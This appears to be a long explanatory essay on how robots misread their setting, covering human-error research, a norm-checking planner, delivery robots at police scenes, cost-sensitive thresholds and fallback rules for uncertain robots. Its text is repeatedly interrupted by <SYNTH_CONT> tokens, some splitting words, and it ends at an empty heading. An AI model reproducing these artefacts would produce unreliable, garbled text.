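The hospital robot TUG behaved the same way everywhere. Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes one interviewee who stood aside for patients and found it insulting that the robot "just barrels right on", and some staff kicked it. According to Mutlu, the robot's behavior happened to suit the relaxed post-natal ward, but people on the busier oncology ward found it demanding and attention-seeking.

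TUG didn't adapt its behavior to the ward it was in, so it didn't mistake one ward for another. But it treated the oncology staff much as a robot would have if it had misclassified their ward as the post-natal unit. A newer robot could repeat the problem even with a perfect recognition score if its list of settings had only one entry, "ward", for both units.

Some of the resentment had causes other than norms. The two units also differed in workload and in who was free to help, and even a more polite robot would have needed someone to load the linen. *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that the manufacturer, Aethon, was using the findings to improve the robot's design.

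### What studies of human error add

People also misread situations. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), Donald Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents and named one type the "mode error", in which someone misclassifies the situation and does what would have been right in the one they had in mind. The name comes from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, someone who typed "edit" in command mode, meaning to insert the word, deleted the whole manuscript and could not undo it. One of Norman's milder examples is a person who picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" at it.

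In Norman's account, the intention, the choice of action and its execution are all correct, and only the reading of the situation is wrong. Engineers who tested the delivery robot's speech, driving and office norms one at a time would therefore find nothing to fix. The comparison is limited because an editor's mode is a state of the machine that a designer can display on the screen or remove, while a hospital room has no such indicator.

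Norman also points out that people find it harder to detect a failure to act than a wrong act. If someone forgets both the act and the intention behind it, almost nothing alerts them or an onlooker. Similarly, a robot's missed duty, such as not calling a nurse, goes unnoticed, while everyone in the room hears it read out the label. Complaints and incident reports will therefore probably undercount missed duties and needless restraint.

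James Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, describes people who misapply a normally good rule because they overlook signs that it doesn't fit. His example is a family doctor who, in the middle of a flu epidemic, fails to recognise that a feverish child has meningitis. The delivery robot misapplies a good rule about reading out labels because it overlooks the blood-pressure cuff. Reason lists failing to apply a good rule as a separate kind of mistake. Misreading the setting once can cause both mistakes, as when the robot reads out the label and also fails to knock.

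Reason and Norman would classify the error differently. Norman counts mode errors among slips, which he defines as unintended actions. Reason uses "slip" for an action that doesn't go as planned, and "mistake" for one that goes as planned but follows an inadequate plan. By Reason's definition, the delivery robot makes a mistake. A program that only compares the robot's actions with its plan can therefore catch slips but will approve everything the robot did in the patient's room.

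Reason also explains that when people have too little information, they tend to default to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context as they see it. A classifier trained mostly on one kind of room is similarly biased toward the familiar reading, although the mechanism is different.

In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. He hit a low railway bridge, and six people died. At the inquest he said he had not had in mind that he was driving a double-decker. Reason classes this as an intruding habit, not a misapplied rule, but it closely resembles a setting error because his driving would have been fine in the other bus. He warns against assuming that terrible results must have terrible causes. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, but operating the wrong control in a nuclear power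 plant can be catastrophic. A robot's mistake about its setting can likewise be trivial in a storeroom and serious at a bedside.

The sociologist Erving Goffman dealt with a harder case, in which even a careful observer may be unable to tell what is going on from what is visible. In *Frame Analysis* (1974), he used "frame" for the principles by which people organise and understand events. *Review Symposium* (Davis and Gamson, 1975) lists three reasons why a frame can collapse. People may be unsure which frame applies, they may be wrong (someone mistakes a film shoot for a bank robbery), or they may disagree (the police blame a heart attack and a detective suspects murder).

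A film shoot can have the same masks, guns and shouting as a real robbery. Goffman used the term "keying" for turning an activity into something patterned on it but quite different, as in a play or a ceremony. A hospital does this when it runs an emergency drill with an actor in the bed. A robot might recognise every object and movement correctly and still call the real emergency team. If the drill's rules forbid real calls, this is a false permission, even though it looks helpful.

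The table of nine combinations assumes that there is one actual setting, but people can disagree about what the setting is. A nurse on her round may treat the room as a workplace while the man in the bed treats it as his bedroom, and sometimes neither is simply wrong. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, explains Goffman's idea of "clearing the frame", which happens when everyone involved has a workably correct view of what is going on and, usually, of how the others see it. By that standard, the robot needs to understand the nurse, and she needs to know what the robot takes the room to be. Otherwise she won't know why it has started reading out a label.

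### A robot that refuses to take pictures in a washroom

Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, built a system that identifies its location before accepting a command. A laser scanner measures the surroundings in three dimensions, and a recognition program turns the measurements into one place label, such as "corridor". The goal manager, which selects the robot's actions, passes this label to a planner as a fact. The planner then looks for a series of actions that achieves the goal without breaking a norm. If there is none, it returns an "unsatisfiable core", a minimal set of goals, norms and action requirements that cannot all be satisfied.

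The researchers demonstrated the planner in a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom. In each place, a person told the robot to report the occupants. This required the robot to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and then report. One norm forbade pictures in the washroom. The planner returned all three steps for the other places, but for the washroom it returned the conflict between taking a picture and being in a washroom. Because the planner works out the whole sequence before the robot starts, the robot can refuse without first making a noise at the people in there. A robot that checked only its next action might have startled them before finding that it couldn't take the picture.

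Jackson and colleagues write a prohibition as a condition that must hold at every step k of the plan:

C ⇒ forbidden(x) means: for all k, not (C_k and x_k)

In this case C is "the robot is in the washroom" and x is "the robot has taken a picture". The two must never be true together.

Suppose the robot is in the washroom but the recognition program outputs "study room". For the planner, C is false at every step, so "C and x" is false whatever the robot does, and the condition holds automatically. The planner therefore returns a plan that includes the noise, the picture and the report. This is a false permission, but the planner's guarantee that its plans follow the norms still holds, because it applies only to the label the planner received.

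In the reverse case, the robot is in the lab but labels it "washroom". It therefore treats taking a picture as forbidden, and because it can't report without one, it refuses a proper command. This is needless restraint if the report was merely convenient, but a missed duty if the safety officer needed a head count during an evacuation and the lab's rules required the robot to provide it.

The robot can confuse the four places in 12 ways, counting each direction separately. In three of these, it mistakes the washroom for another place and takes a forbidden picture. In another three, it mistakes another place for the washroom and refuses without justification. The remaining six, such as mistaking the lab for the study room, make no difference to this command.

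The two harmful errors also differ in how easily a person could spot them. When the robot refuses, the planner's output includes the norm about washrooms. Jackson and colleagues left spoken refusals to future work, but if the robot said this aloud, anyone in the lab would know at once what had gone wrong. A plan to take a picture includes no such explanation, and the people in the washroom might learn of the mistake only after the robot had taken the picture.

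Their validation showed that the planner refuses correctly when it receives the correct label, but they report no trial with a wrong label and no error rate for the four places. The researchers recorded the laser data in advance and played it back, partly to avoid gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the robot made plans without carrying them out.

The system also identifies places, which are only part of a setting. If someone were changing clothes in the lab, the system would correctly label the room "lab" and the planner would still approve the picture. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that additional sensing could give more detail about the context.

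### Robots at police cordons and a restaurant table

Outside the laboratory it is much harder to tell whether a robot misread its setting. In June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were investigating a possible weapons-related incident when a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot arrived with a food order. *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, on the police news site Officer, reports that the robot did not respond to orders to turn around and kept moving towards the restricted area. ClickOnDetroit's *DoorDash robot rolls up on SWAT standoff* also reports that it did not follow police commands until officers called a technician to remove it.

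DoorDash gave a different account, saying that the robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely while the authorities managed the scene, according to a statement quoted by Moritz in *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene*. The accounts may describe different moments, since the robot could have driven in before stopping. The report on Officer credits a local television station for the sequence of events and discloses that it was written with the help of generative AI, so it is not strong evidence of the exact order.

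Dot's behavior has several possible explanations. It may have mistaken a police operation for an ordinary street, in which case driving on was a false permission and ignoring the order was a missed duty. It may have had no means of understanding a shouted order. It may have correctly detected a blockage and followed a rule to stop at blockages, which works for roadworks but doesn't help officers who want the robot gone. Or a person may have been involved, because DoorDash's operators can step in remotely when Dot gets confused, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone did.

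The company's statement doesn't settle the matter either. A robot that exactly follows the norms of an ordinary street is behaving as designed, even in the middle of a police operation. Stopping is not always safe, since it leaves the robot wherever it is.

In a similar case in Los Angeles in 2022, a Serve Robotics robot crossed police tape near Hollywood High School, where officers were responding to a suspected shooting. TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn't have* (2022) gives the company's account that a remote operator had taken control, as company policy required at every intersection. The operator stopped at the tape but drove on after bystanders lifted it and seemed to wave the robot through. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the robot would never have crossed on its own.

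Gizmodo's *Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene* includes a witness's less orderly account, in which the robot kept trying to get round the tape until a cameraman lifted it. If, as Serve says, an operator was in control, the operator misread the role of the cameraman, who could lift police tape but had no authority to let anyone through. In that case, the error was a false permission by the operator, and the incident provides no evidence of what the robot would have done alone.

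A third incident probably has little to do with misreading a setting. At a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in California, a dancing robot knocked over tableware and scattered utensils across diners' tables while staff struggled to restrain it. Jacobs calls this a malfunction in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, but the company said that the robot was working properly and was closer to the diners than usual. If so, dancing suited the occasion, but the robot was too close to the dishes.

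Public reports do not show what any of these three robots recognised. To establish that a robot misread its setting, an investigator would need to know what kind of situation it took itself to be in, which norms it was following and whether a person was controlling it. Serve said whether a person was controlling its robot, but in the statements these outlets quote, none of the three companies included its robot's record of the scene.

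## Which mistakes cost more, and how should that change what the robot does?

While Ayub and Wagner drove Pepper round their campus, the robot also learned which of its actions people allow in each kind of place. Its results for bathrooms and kitchens included these:

| Is it allowed? | Bathroom | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing images | No [0, 0] | Yes [1, 1] |
| Speaking loudly | No [0, 0] | Yes [1, 1] |
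| Listening | Yes [1, 1] | Yes [1, 1] |

Mistaking a bathroom for a kitchen is the worse error for Pepper, because it may then film someone undressing. If it makes the opposite mistake, it leaves its camera off and keeps its voice down, and at worst somebody misses a picture or doesn't hear a sentence.

The intervals in brackets show how sure Pepper is of a norm, not how much harm breaking it would do, so filming and shouting in a bathroom both get [0, 0]. They also suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. Pepper could ask only three yes-or-no questions at each location, and an experimenter typed the answers, basing them on earlier studies of norms. Pepper visited two bathrooms and learned about six actions there, so each bathroom entry rests on a single answer about one bathroom. By the time Pepper asked, it had already filmed the room to work out where it was. A robot that obeyed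 the norm against filming would have to recognise bathrooms in some other way, perhaps from a map or a laser scan.

### When is it worth filming?

Suppose a robot is in a room that is a bathroom with probability p or a kitchen with probability 1 − p. It can film or leave its camera off. Filming in a bathroom is a false permission that does harm H. Leaving the camera off in a kitchen is needless restraint that loses a picture worth M. The other two outcomes cause no harm or loss.

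| | Bathroom (p) | Kitchen (1 − p) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | H | 0 | pH |
| Leave the camera off | 0 | M | (1 − p)M |

The robot should film only if that has the lower expected cost:

pH < (1 − p)M

Adding pM to both sides gives p(H + M) < M, and therefore

p < M / (M + H)

Suppose H is 100 and M is 5 (both invented). The threshold is then 5/105, or 4.8%. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a bathroom and a 90% chance that it is in a kitchen, it should leave the camera off, even though "kitchen" is much more likely. Filming has an expected loss of 10% × 100 = 10, while leaving the camera off has an expected loss of 90% × 5 = 4.5.

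Over 100 such rooms, a robot that trusted the more likely label would make 10 mistakes and do 1,000 units of harm. The cautious robot would make 90 mistakes but do only 450 units of harm.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to M, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%, which means the robot follows whichever label is more likely. A robot that always does this therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, whether or not its designers intended that.

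M also depends on the errand. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) says that context determines how much weight a robot should give to aims such as safety, comfort and politeness. One of its examples is a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than getting there. Similarly, if a smoke alarm is sounding and a picture would show whether the cooker is on fire, M might be 500 instead of 5, which would raise the threshold to 83%.

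### A separate threshold for each action

With more than two possible settings, the robot adds up the cost of an action over all of them:

expected cost of a = sum of p(i) × C(a, i) over all settings i

Here p(i) is the probability of setting i, and C(a, i) is the cost of taking action a in that setting. The robot calculates the expected cost of every available action, including doing nothing, and picks the action with the lowest.

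Suppose it assigns 60% to a kitchen, 37% to a library and 3% to a bathroom. Pepper's experimenter allowed filming in the library but not loud speech. Let loud speech cost 10 wherever it is forbidden, and let a low voice cost 5 in a kitchen, where people may not hear it. With these invented numbers, the two decisions come out differently:

| | Cost of doing it | Cost of refraining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
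| Film | 3% × 100 = 3 | 97% × 5 = 4.85 | Film |
| Speak loudly | 40% × 10 = 4 | 60% × 5 = 3 | Keep its voice down |

The robot films, even though filming can do far more harm than loud speech, because the probability of the only setting that forbids it is below the 4.8% threshold for filming. It keeps its voice down because a library and a bathroom both forbid loud speech, and their combined probability of 40% is above the threshold of 5/15, or 33%. Listening needs no threshold, since every setting Pepper asked about allows it.

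As a result, the robot follows kitchen norms for its camera and library norms for its voice. Software that passes on only the most likely label can't produce this mixture.

### Credit cards, loans and a shared baseline

The rule comes from cost-sensitive classification, a branch of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general version and points out that it may be best to act as if a less probable class were the true one. A bank, for example, can reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan recommends training the classifier as usual and applying the costs when deciding what to do. A hospital could then change the cost of a robot's mistake without retraining the recognition software.

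The same kind of mistake can do more harm in one case than in another. A fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment, so the threshold for refusing should depend on its size. Similarly, filming an empty bathroom does much less harm than filming an occupied one. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, describes work with Zadrozny on cases where a program has to estimate both the costs and the probabilities because neither is known in advance. Most robots would be in that situation.

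Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known loan dataset, for example, assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one, even though the bank has the same amount of cash after either rejection. The filming table also uses different starting points, because it compares each outcome with the best the robot could have done in that room. This is harmless when choosing between two actions, since only the difference between them in each room matters. But it becomes a problem if a designer counts the same thing twice. Entering the kitchen picture as both a gain of 5 for filming and a loss of 5 for not filming makes the difference 10 and raises the threshold from 4.8% to 9.1%. At p = 7%, the robot would then film when it shouldn't.

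### Asking people how bad a mistake is

The costs of 100 and 5 were invented, and a real robot needs better ones. One way to get them is to ask people. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, report a survey in which 50 people imagined living with a robot and rated 20 of its mistakes from 1 (small) to 7 (big). These are some of the averages:

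| The robot's mistake | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Puts your phone in the toaster instead of charging it | 6.18 |
| Reveals your private information to a visitor | 6.12 |
| Forgets to turn off the cooker | 5.62 |
| Forgets to remind you of a job interview | 5.60 |
| Brings a dishwashing tablet instead of paracetamol | 5.28 |
| Plays loud music when you have just fallen asleep | 4.70 |
| Shows you the news on a screen facing away from you | 2.96 |

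None of the 20 descriptions mentions a misread setting, but a robot that mistook a visitor for a member of the household could well reveal something private. The cooker and interview cases are both failures to act, and they rank near the top. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that a missed duty is minor because the robot did nothing.

The ratings are less suitable as costs. People rated the revealed secret worse than the dishwashing tablet, which could poison someone, so a robot that used these ratings would guard secrets more carefully than medicines. The scale also stops at 7, so it can't represent one mistake being 20 times as bad as another. If a designer used 6.12 for H (the revealed secret) and 2.96 for M (the badly placed screen), the threshold would be 33%, and the robot would film in a room that had a 30% chance of being a bathroom. It might be better to ask people how many missed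 kitchen pictures they would accept to prevent one recording in a bathroom, because the threshold depends on that ratio.

Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2017) described the ratings in *Human Perceptions of the Severity of Domestic Robot Errors* as consistent and found no significant differences by age or gender. But ratings ranged from 1 to 7 for 16 of the 20 mistakes, and a mistake can average 4 even if hardly anyone considers it moderate.

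People also seem to judge severity by the danger to themselves. In *Personal Safety is More Important Than Cost of Damage During Robot Failure*, Adubor, St. John and Steinfeld (2017) found that people rated falling drinking glasses as more severe than a falling laptop, although the researchers had expected ratings to follow the price of what the robot damaged. People may have been standing near where the glass would break. A survey of bystanders could therefore miss harm to people who aren't in the room, such as the patient whose details the robot has read out.

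Larger collections of ratings exist for ordinary behaviour. *GRACE* (2024) uses MannersDB+, which has pictures of three robots in 1,000 home scenes each. For these scenes, 9,238 people rated how appropriate nine actions, such as vacuuming, would be. Since the ratings vary with the scene, they could help estimate how much worse an action is in one setting than in another. But they measure appropriateness, not harm, and *StARS* (2026) cautions that models trained on combined ratings may hide real disagreement between people.

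Mistakes can also make people less willing to accept the robot's help later. In a second study by Rossi and colleagues, 154 people followed an online story about a home robot and then decided what to do about a kitchen fire. Most of those who had seen the robot make severe mistakes both early and late in the story would not leave the fire to it. H should therefore include some allowance for help that people will refuse in future.

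### Is blame a better measure?

Another way to weigh mistakes is by how much people would blame the robot for them. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people about a dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save several. Participants blamed a robot more than a human for not making the sacrifice. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three more studies, in which people blamed a robot more for inaction than for action, and a human more for action than for inaction. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) reports similar judgements in Japan and the United States.

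If this carried over to everyday settings, designers could not treat doing nothing as the safe choice. It may not, since few delivery robots face life-or-death choices. The pattern also depends on the robot's appearance. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions*, it held for a mechanical-looking robot, but people judged a humanoid one much as they judged a human. The evidence is weaker still when a robot only gives advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people gave a robot that advised inaction an average blame score of 5.26, against 3.39 for a human who gave the same advice. For advising action, the scores were 4.16 and 3.30. The difference between the robot's two scores was inconclusive.

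*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reports that people blamed a robot less when its action ended in harm than when it did not. A robot that minimised blame could therefore choose the harmful outcome.

Designers might also let a language model estimate how bad each mistake would be, but the model could have a bias towards inaction. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes a test for this that reverses the outcome of inaction. In one version of a scenario, an injured deer lives unless you put it down. In the other, a friend will put it down unless you step in. A model that recommends doing nothing in both versions is favouring inaction itself, because the deer lives in one and dies in the other. For a robot, the equivalent pair would be whether to switch on a camera that is off and whether to switch off one that is on.

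### Steering round critically ill patients

In emergency departments, designers have set by hand how much weight a robot gives to each mistake. *Robot, Uninterrupted* (Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) reports that staff there are interrupted as often as once every six minutes, and research links these interruptions to clinical errors and unfinished tasks. A supply robot that cuts through a team treating a heart attack could do serious harm, while cutting between two nurses chatting might only be rude.

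Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*, built a navigation program called SafeDQN that tries to tell these situations apart. It assumes that very ill patients have more staff around them and that the staff move faster. From a video of each patient's treatment it calculates an acuity score, an estimate of how urgently ill the patient is:

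acuity score = v × P / (1 + T)

Here v is the average speed of movement in the video, P is the largest number of people visible, and T is the number of patients being treated in the department.

The program learned its routes by trial and error on a simulated map, collecting rewards and penalties as it moved from square to square:

| Event | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1.00 |
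| Ordinary step | −0.04 |
| Passing a less urgent patient | −0.15 |
| Returning to a square | −0.25 |
| Passing a critically ill patient | −0.30 |
| Entering the area of a patient room | −0.75 |

These numbers are penalties for the robot's actions. The penalty for passing a critically ill patient is 0.26 larger than for an ordinary step, so, ignoring any discount for later rewards, the robot should take a detour of up to six extra steps to avoid it. The penalty for entering a patient room is more than twice that for passing a resuscitation in the corridor. Taylor and colleagues worked with emergency staff for several years on the design, but they don't explain in the paper how they arrived at these ratios.

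They cut 689 short training clips from YouTube videos, including medical documentaries. A person detector counted the people in each clip, and they used the count to label the clip high acuity (139 clips) or low acuity (550). They placed five clips of each kind at random on four maps and compared SafeDQN over 100 runs with a random walk and two standard shortest-path methods, A* and Dijkstra.

Overall, SafeDQN incurred significantly fewer penalties for passing critically ill patients than any other method. The difference was clearest on the fourth map with one of the two ways of measuring movement, where SafeDQN averaged 0.3 of these penalties per run, compared with 1.0 for A* and 1.5 for Dijkstra. It passed more of the less urgent patients there (1.4, compared with 0.2 and 0.1), a trade-off its penalties encourage. On the second map, with the other way of measuring movement, SafeDQN did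 worse than A*, averaging 17.2 steps instead of 11.2 and 0.1 penalties for passing critically ill patients instead of none.

The shortest-path methods didn't take patients into account, so the results show that some penalty for disturbing patients is better than none, but not that these particular penalties are right. SafeDQN's routes were also shorter on average than those of either shortest-path method. That shouldn't be possible from the same starting points, so the methods probably ran on different layouts.

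SafeDQN's weak point is reading the setting. A headcount would label five colleagues round a birthday cake as high acuity, and a lone nurse with a patient who has just stopped breathing as low acuity. SafeDQN applies the full penalty for whichever label it has, as if the label were certain. Under the rule for filming, the penalty for a patient with a 40% chance of being critically ill would instead be 40% × 0.30 + 60% × 0.15 = 0.21. Taylor and colleagues tested the program only in simulation and planned to try it on a physical robot in a medical training centre.

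### One person's privacy against another's convenience

Adding up losses hides the fact that different people bear them. The person in the bathroom suffers H, while somebody else gets the kitchen picture. Suppose the robot visits 1,000 rooms, each with a 4% chance of being a bathroom. The expected loss is 4,000 if it films in all of them and 4,800 if it films in none, so the rule recommends filming. The robot then records about 40 bathrooms, and the people in them get nothing in return. A designer can respond by keeping a separate total for each group, or by giving more weight to harm that falls on people who never agreed to have the robot there. But someone has to choose the weights, and even people in the same job may disagree. The emergency doctors whom Matsumoto and colleagues interviewed had conflicting opinions about which robot behaviours were appropriate.

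Setting any threshold for when a robot may film requires comparing privacy with delay, even if one objects that they have no common scale. Elkan notes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness rather than money, but this doesn't explain how to compare privacy with delay. A robot that films whenever the chance of a bathroom is below 1% is treating one bathroom recording as 99 times as bad as a missed picture, even if nobody wrote that number down. Writing it down lets a hospital's patients and staff argue about it. Some of them may still say that no number of useful pictures could justify the recording, and changing the ratio would not resolve their objection.

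### When the probabilities are off

A threshold can lead to the wrong choice if the probabilities the robot compares with it are inaccurate. If a classifier gives a 3% chance of a bathroom when the true figure is 10%, the robot films and incurs an expected cost of 10 instead of 4.5. Elkan describes a common type of classifier that usually gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but still tends to rank cases correctly. He suggests choosing the threshold by testing it on real cases instead of taking it from the formula.

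Moving a robot to another building can also spoil its probabilities. Suppose its training pictures were half bathrooms and half kitchens, but in the new building only one in ten of these rooms is a bathroom. If the rooms look the same as before and only the proportions have changed, Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the odds:

new odds = old odds × (1/9) / (1/1)

A reported 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Dividing by 9 gives odds of 0.048, or a probability of 4.5%. The uncorrected robot would keep its camera off, while the corrected one would film because 4.5% is just under the threshold. In a changing area with many more bathrooms than kitchens, the same kind of correction would make the robot more cautious.

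Low thresholds are also hard to test. Engineers would need to check about 3,000 rooms that the robot classifies as safe to film, and find no bathrooms among them, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such rooms are bathrooms.

### Fixed limits on serious breaches

Setting the harm very high can stop the robot from doing its job. If H is a million and M is still 5, the threshold falls to about one in 200,000. No camera can rule out a bathroom with that confidence, so the robot never films anywhere. Taylor and colleagues mention a milder version of this problem. In a department with many critically ill patients, the robot may have to reserve the high-acuity label for the worst cases so that it can still find a path.

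Part of the answer is to count the unlikely disasters on both sides. A robot that refuses to move also has a tiny chance of causing great harm, for example by not delivering a drug that someone turns out to need. Once both chances are in the sum, doing nothing no longer wins automatically. (A worst-case rule, which ignores probabilities altogether, is a different kind of caution, and asking someone would add a third option with its own cost.)

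Designers can also take the worst harms out of the sum and set a fixed limit on their probability. The robot then chooses

the action with the lowest expected cost, among those with a probability of a serious breach of at most L

With L at 0.1%, the robot could not film in any of the rooms with a 4% chance of being a bathroom, however useful the pictures were. Someone would have to decide only that such a recording is serious, not exactly how bad it is. Safe reinforcement learning, which Taylor and colleagues describe as learning to collect the most reward while respecting safety constraints, uses a similar idea.

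A limit on each action does not keep the total risk low, though. A robot that takes a 0.1% risk 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of at least one breach, if the risks are independent, so a hospital may prefer a limit per month or per patient. L also implies a ratio of H to M, since with M at 5 it has the same effect as setting H to 4,995. But L does not adjust when M changes. If the smoke alarm is sounding and M is 500, the expected-cost rule would let the robot film with up to an 83% chance that it is in a bathroom, while the fixed limit would still stop it at 0.1%. Designers can add an exception for emergencies, but the robot could misread those too.

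Sometimes every option exceeds the limit. Suppose a robot finds a man lying motionless on the floor and can't tell whether he is a patient or an actor in a training drill. If it calls the emergency team, it may draw them away from someone who needs them, and if it doesn't, he may die. Both choices exceed the limit, so the robot has to compare their expected harm instead.

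## Should an unsure robot follow the strictest norms?

To choose the action with the least expected harm, a robot needs to know how likely each setting is and how harmful each mistake would be, and it may know neither. Designers can instead give it fallback norms to follow while it is too unsure of its setting to choose one norm set. Using the strictest set as the fallback, so that the robot behaves as though it is in a bathroom whenever it might be, works well for Pepper's camera. It is much weaker as a general policy, because settings differ in what they require as well as in what they forbid, and a robot that holds back when it should act can do serious harm.

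### Four fallback rules

People who recommend caution may have any of four rules in mind. Each starts from a list of settings the robot still considers plausible, such as those with a probability of at least 1%.

- Permitted everywhere: do only what every plausible setting permits.
- Smallest worst cost: work out what each act would cost in the plausible setting where it does most harm, and choose the act for which that figure is lowest.
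- Smallest worst regret: do the same with regret, which is the extra cost of an act compared with the best act available in that setting.
- Stop and wait: stop, or withdraw to somewhere out of the way, until the setting becomes clear.

If C(a, i) is again the cost of act a in setting i, the cost and regret rules minimise these quantities:

worst cost of a = largest C(a, i) over all plausible settings i

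worst regret of a = largest [C(a, i) − lowest C(b, i) over all acts b] over all plausible settings i

Suppose a hospital robot hears a thud behind a closed door. Either a patient has fallen, or someone who is changing has dropped a bag. With invented costs, its options look like this:

| | Patient has fallen | Someone is changing | Worst cost | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door and send a nurse a picture | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
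| Call a nurse without looking | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Wait in the corridor | 200 | 0 | 200 | 110 |

Under the worst-cost rule, the robot opens the door. A fall is bad whatever the robot does, but a picture would help the nurse slightly, so the robot risks walking in on someone undressed to save 5 units. Under the regret rule, which leaves out the 90 units that no act could prevent, the robot calls the nurse. It also calls the nurse under the permitted-everywhere rule, if the ward forbids opening the door on someone who is changing and requires the robot to report a fall. Under the stop-and-wait rule, a patient who has fallen stays on the floor.

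### What Pepper could still do

The permissions that Pepper learned on its campus make it possible to try the permitted-everywhere rule on real entries. Ayub and Wagner recorded these for three kinds of place:

| Is it allowed? | Bathroom | Kitchen | Classroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking loudly | No [0, 0] | Yes [1, 1] | No [0, 0] |
| Speaking quietly | Yes [1, 1] | Mixed [0.5, 1] | Mixed [0, 0.5] |
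| Staying silent | Yes [1, 1] | Yes [1, 1] | Mixed [0, 0.5] |
| Listening | Yes [1, 1] | Yes [1, 1] | Yes [1, 1] |
| Filming | No [0, 0] | Yes [1, 1] | Never asked |
| Moving around | Yes [1, 1] | Never asked | Never asked |

If Pepper can't tell whether it is in a kitchen or a bathroom, it has to give up filming and loud speech. It can stay silent and listen. It can also speak quietly if its designers accept the interval [0.5, 1] as permission. The interval is that wide because the experimenter gave different answers in the two kitchens. Pepper never asked about moving around in a kitchen, so if it does only what it knows is permitted, it has to stay where it is.

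An unsure robot that follows the strictest norms may have to stay still and turn off its camera. It then can't leave the room, and it loses the pictures that might have shown it was in a kitchen, so its caution can prolong its uncertainty.

Adding the classroom to the list makes things worse, because the answers about silence conflict there too. No speech option is now clearly permitted, but a robot is always either speaking or silent, so Pepper has nothing it may do if it follows the rule exactly. A designer could tell it to pick the option with the weakest objections, but that is a different rule, and Pepper might then do something that one of the settings forbids.

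The mixed entries are also less reliable than they look, because they may depend on the order of the answers. Pepper's entry of [0, 0.5] for quiet speech in a library came from a "no" in the first library and a "yes" in the second. The kitchen's [0.5, 1] probably came from a "yes" followed by a "no". If so, the same two answers support permission in one order but not in the other, and whether a cautious Pepper may speak quietly in a kitchen depends on which kitchen it visited first.

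### One bathroom in a thousand rooms

Adding a setting to the list can only reduce what the permitted-everywhere rule allows, so it matters how unlikely a setting must be before the robot drops it. Suppose the chance of a bathroom is 0.1%, and the losses are the same as in the earlier threshold example: 100 for filming in a bathroom and 5 for missing a picture in a kitchen. The worst loss is 100 if the robot films and 5 if it leaves the camera off, so under the worst-case rule it leaves the camera off, as it would if the chance were 50%.

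Expected harm instead favors filming. Filming causes 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 units of harm on average, and leaving the camera off causes 99.9% × 5 = 4.995. The worst-cost rule would do less harm on average only if recording someone in a bathroom were more than 999 times as bad as missing a kitchen picture, as some people would say it is.

The robot could film in these rooms if it ignored any setting with a probability below 1%, but a tiny change in probability could then reverse its decision. It would film if the chance of a bathroom were 0.9% and refuse if it were 1.1%. The cutoff also requires the probabilities that the worst-cost rule was supposed to do without.

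The best argument for the worst-cost rule is that those probabilities may be badly wrong. If a classifier underestimates the chance that the robot is in a bathroom, the expected-cost rule could leave the camera on, while the worst-cost rule would still keep it off. A designer who hasn't tested the classifier in the building where it will work has good reason to prefer the cruder rule, at least for cameras.

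### Is there always a strictest set of norms?

The argument for strict norms goes roughly like this. A robot can't tell which of several settings it is in, and one of them forbids everything the others forbid. If the robot obeys that setting's norms, it won't break the norms of any of them, and at worst it will hold back unnecessarily. Holding back harms nobody, so the robot should keep to the strict norms until it knows more.

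For a camera in a room that is either a kitchen or a bathroom, this is close to right. But many pairs of settings have no stricter member. Pepper's experimenter allowed filming in the library but not in the bathroom, and quiet speech in the bathroom but in only one of the two libraries. (A sentence in the paper says that Pepper never asked about filming in a library, but the paper's table records a "yes".)

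A designer can avoid this problem by combining the prohibitions of both places, so that the robot neither films nor speaks. Duties are harder to combine. Suppose a patient in a hospital corridor has put his hand on a robot. If he is learning to walk again and leaning on it for balance, the robot must keep still. If he has only touched it in passing and a team with a resuscitation trolley is coming up behind, it must clear the way. Either action would be wrong in one of these cases, so there is no strict option to choose. The regret rule still gives an answer, but it requires someone to decide whether a fall or a delay is worse.

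### When silence does harm

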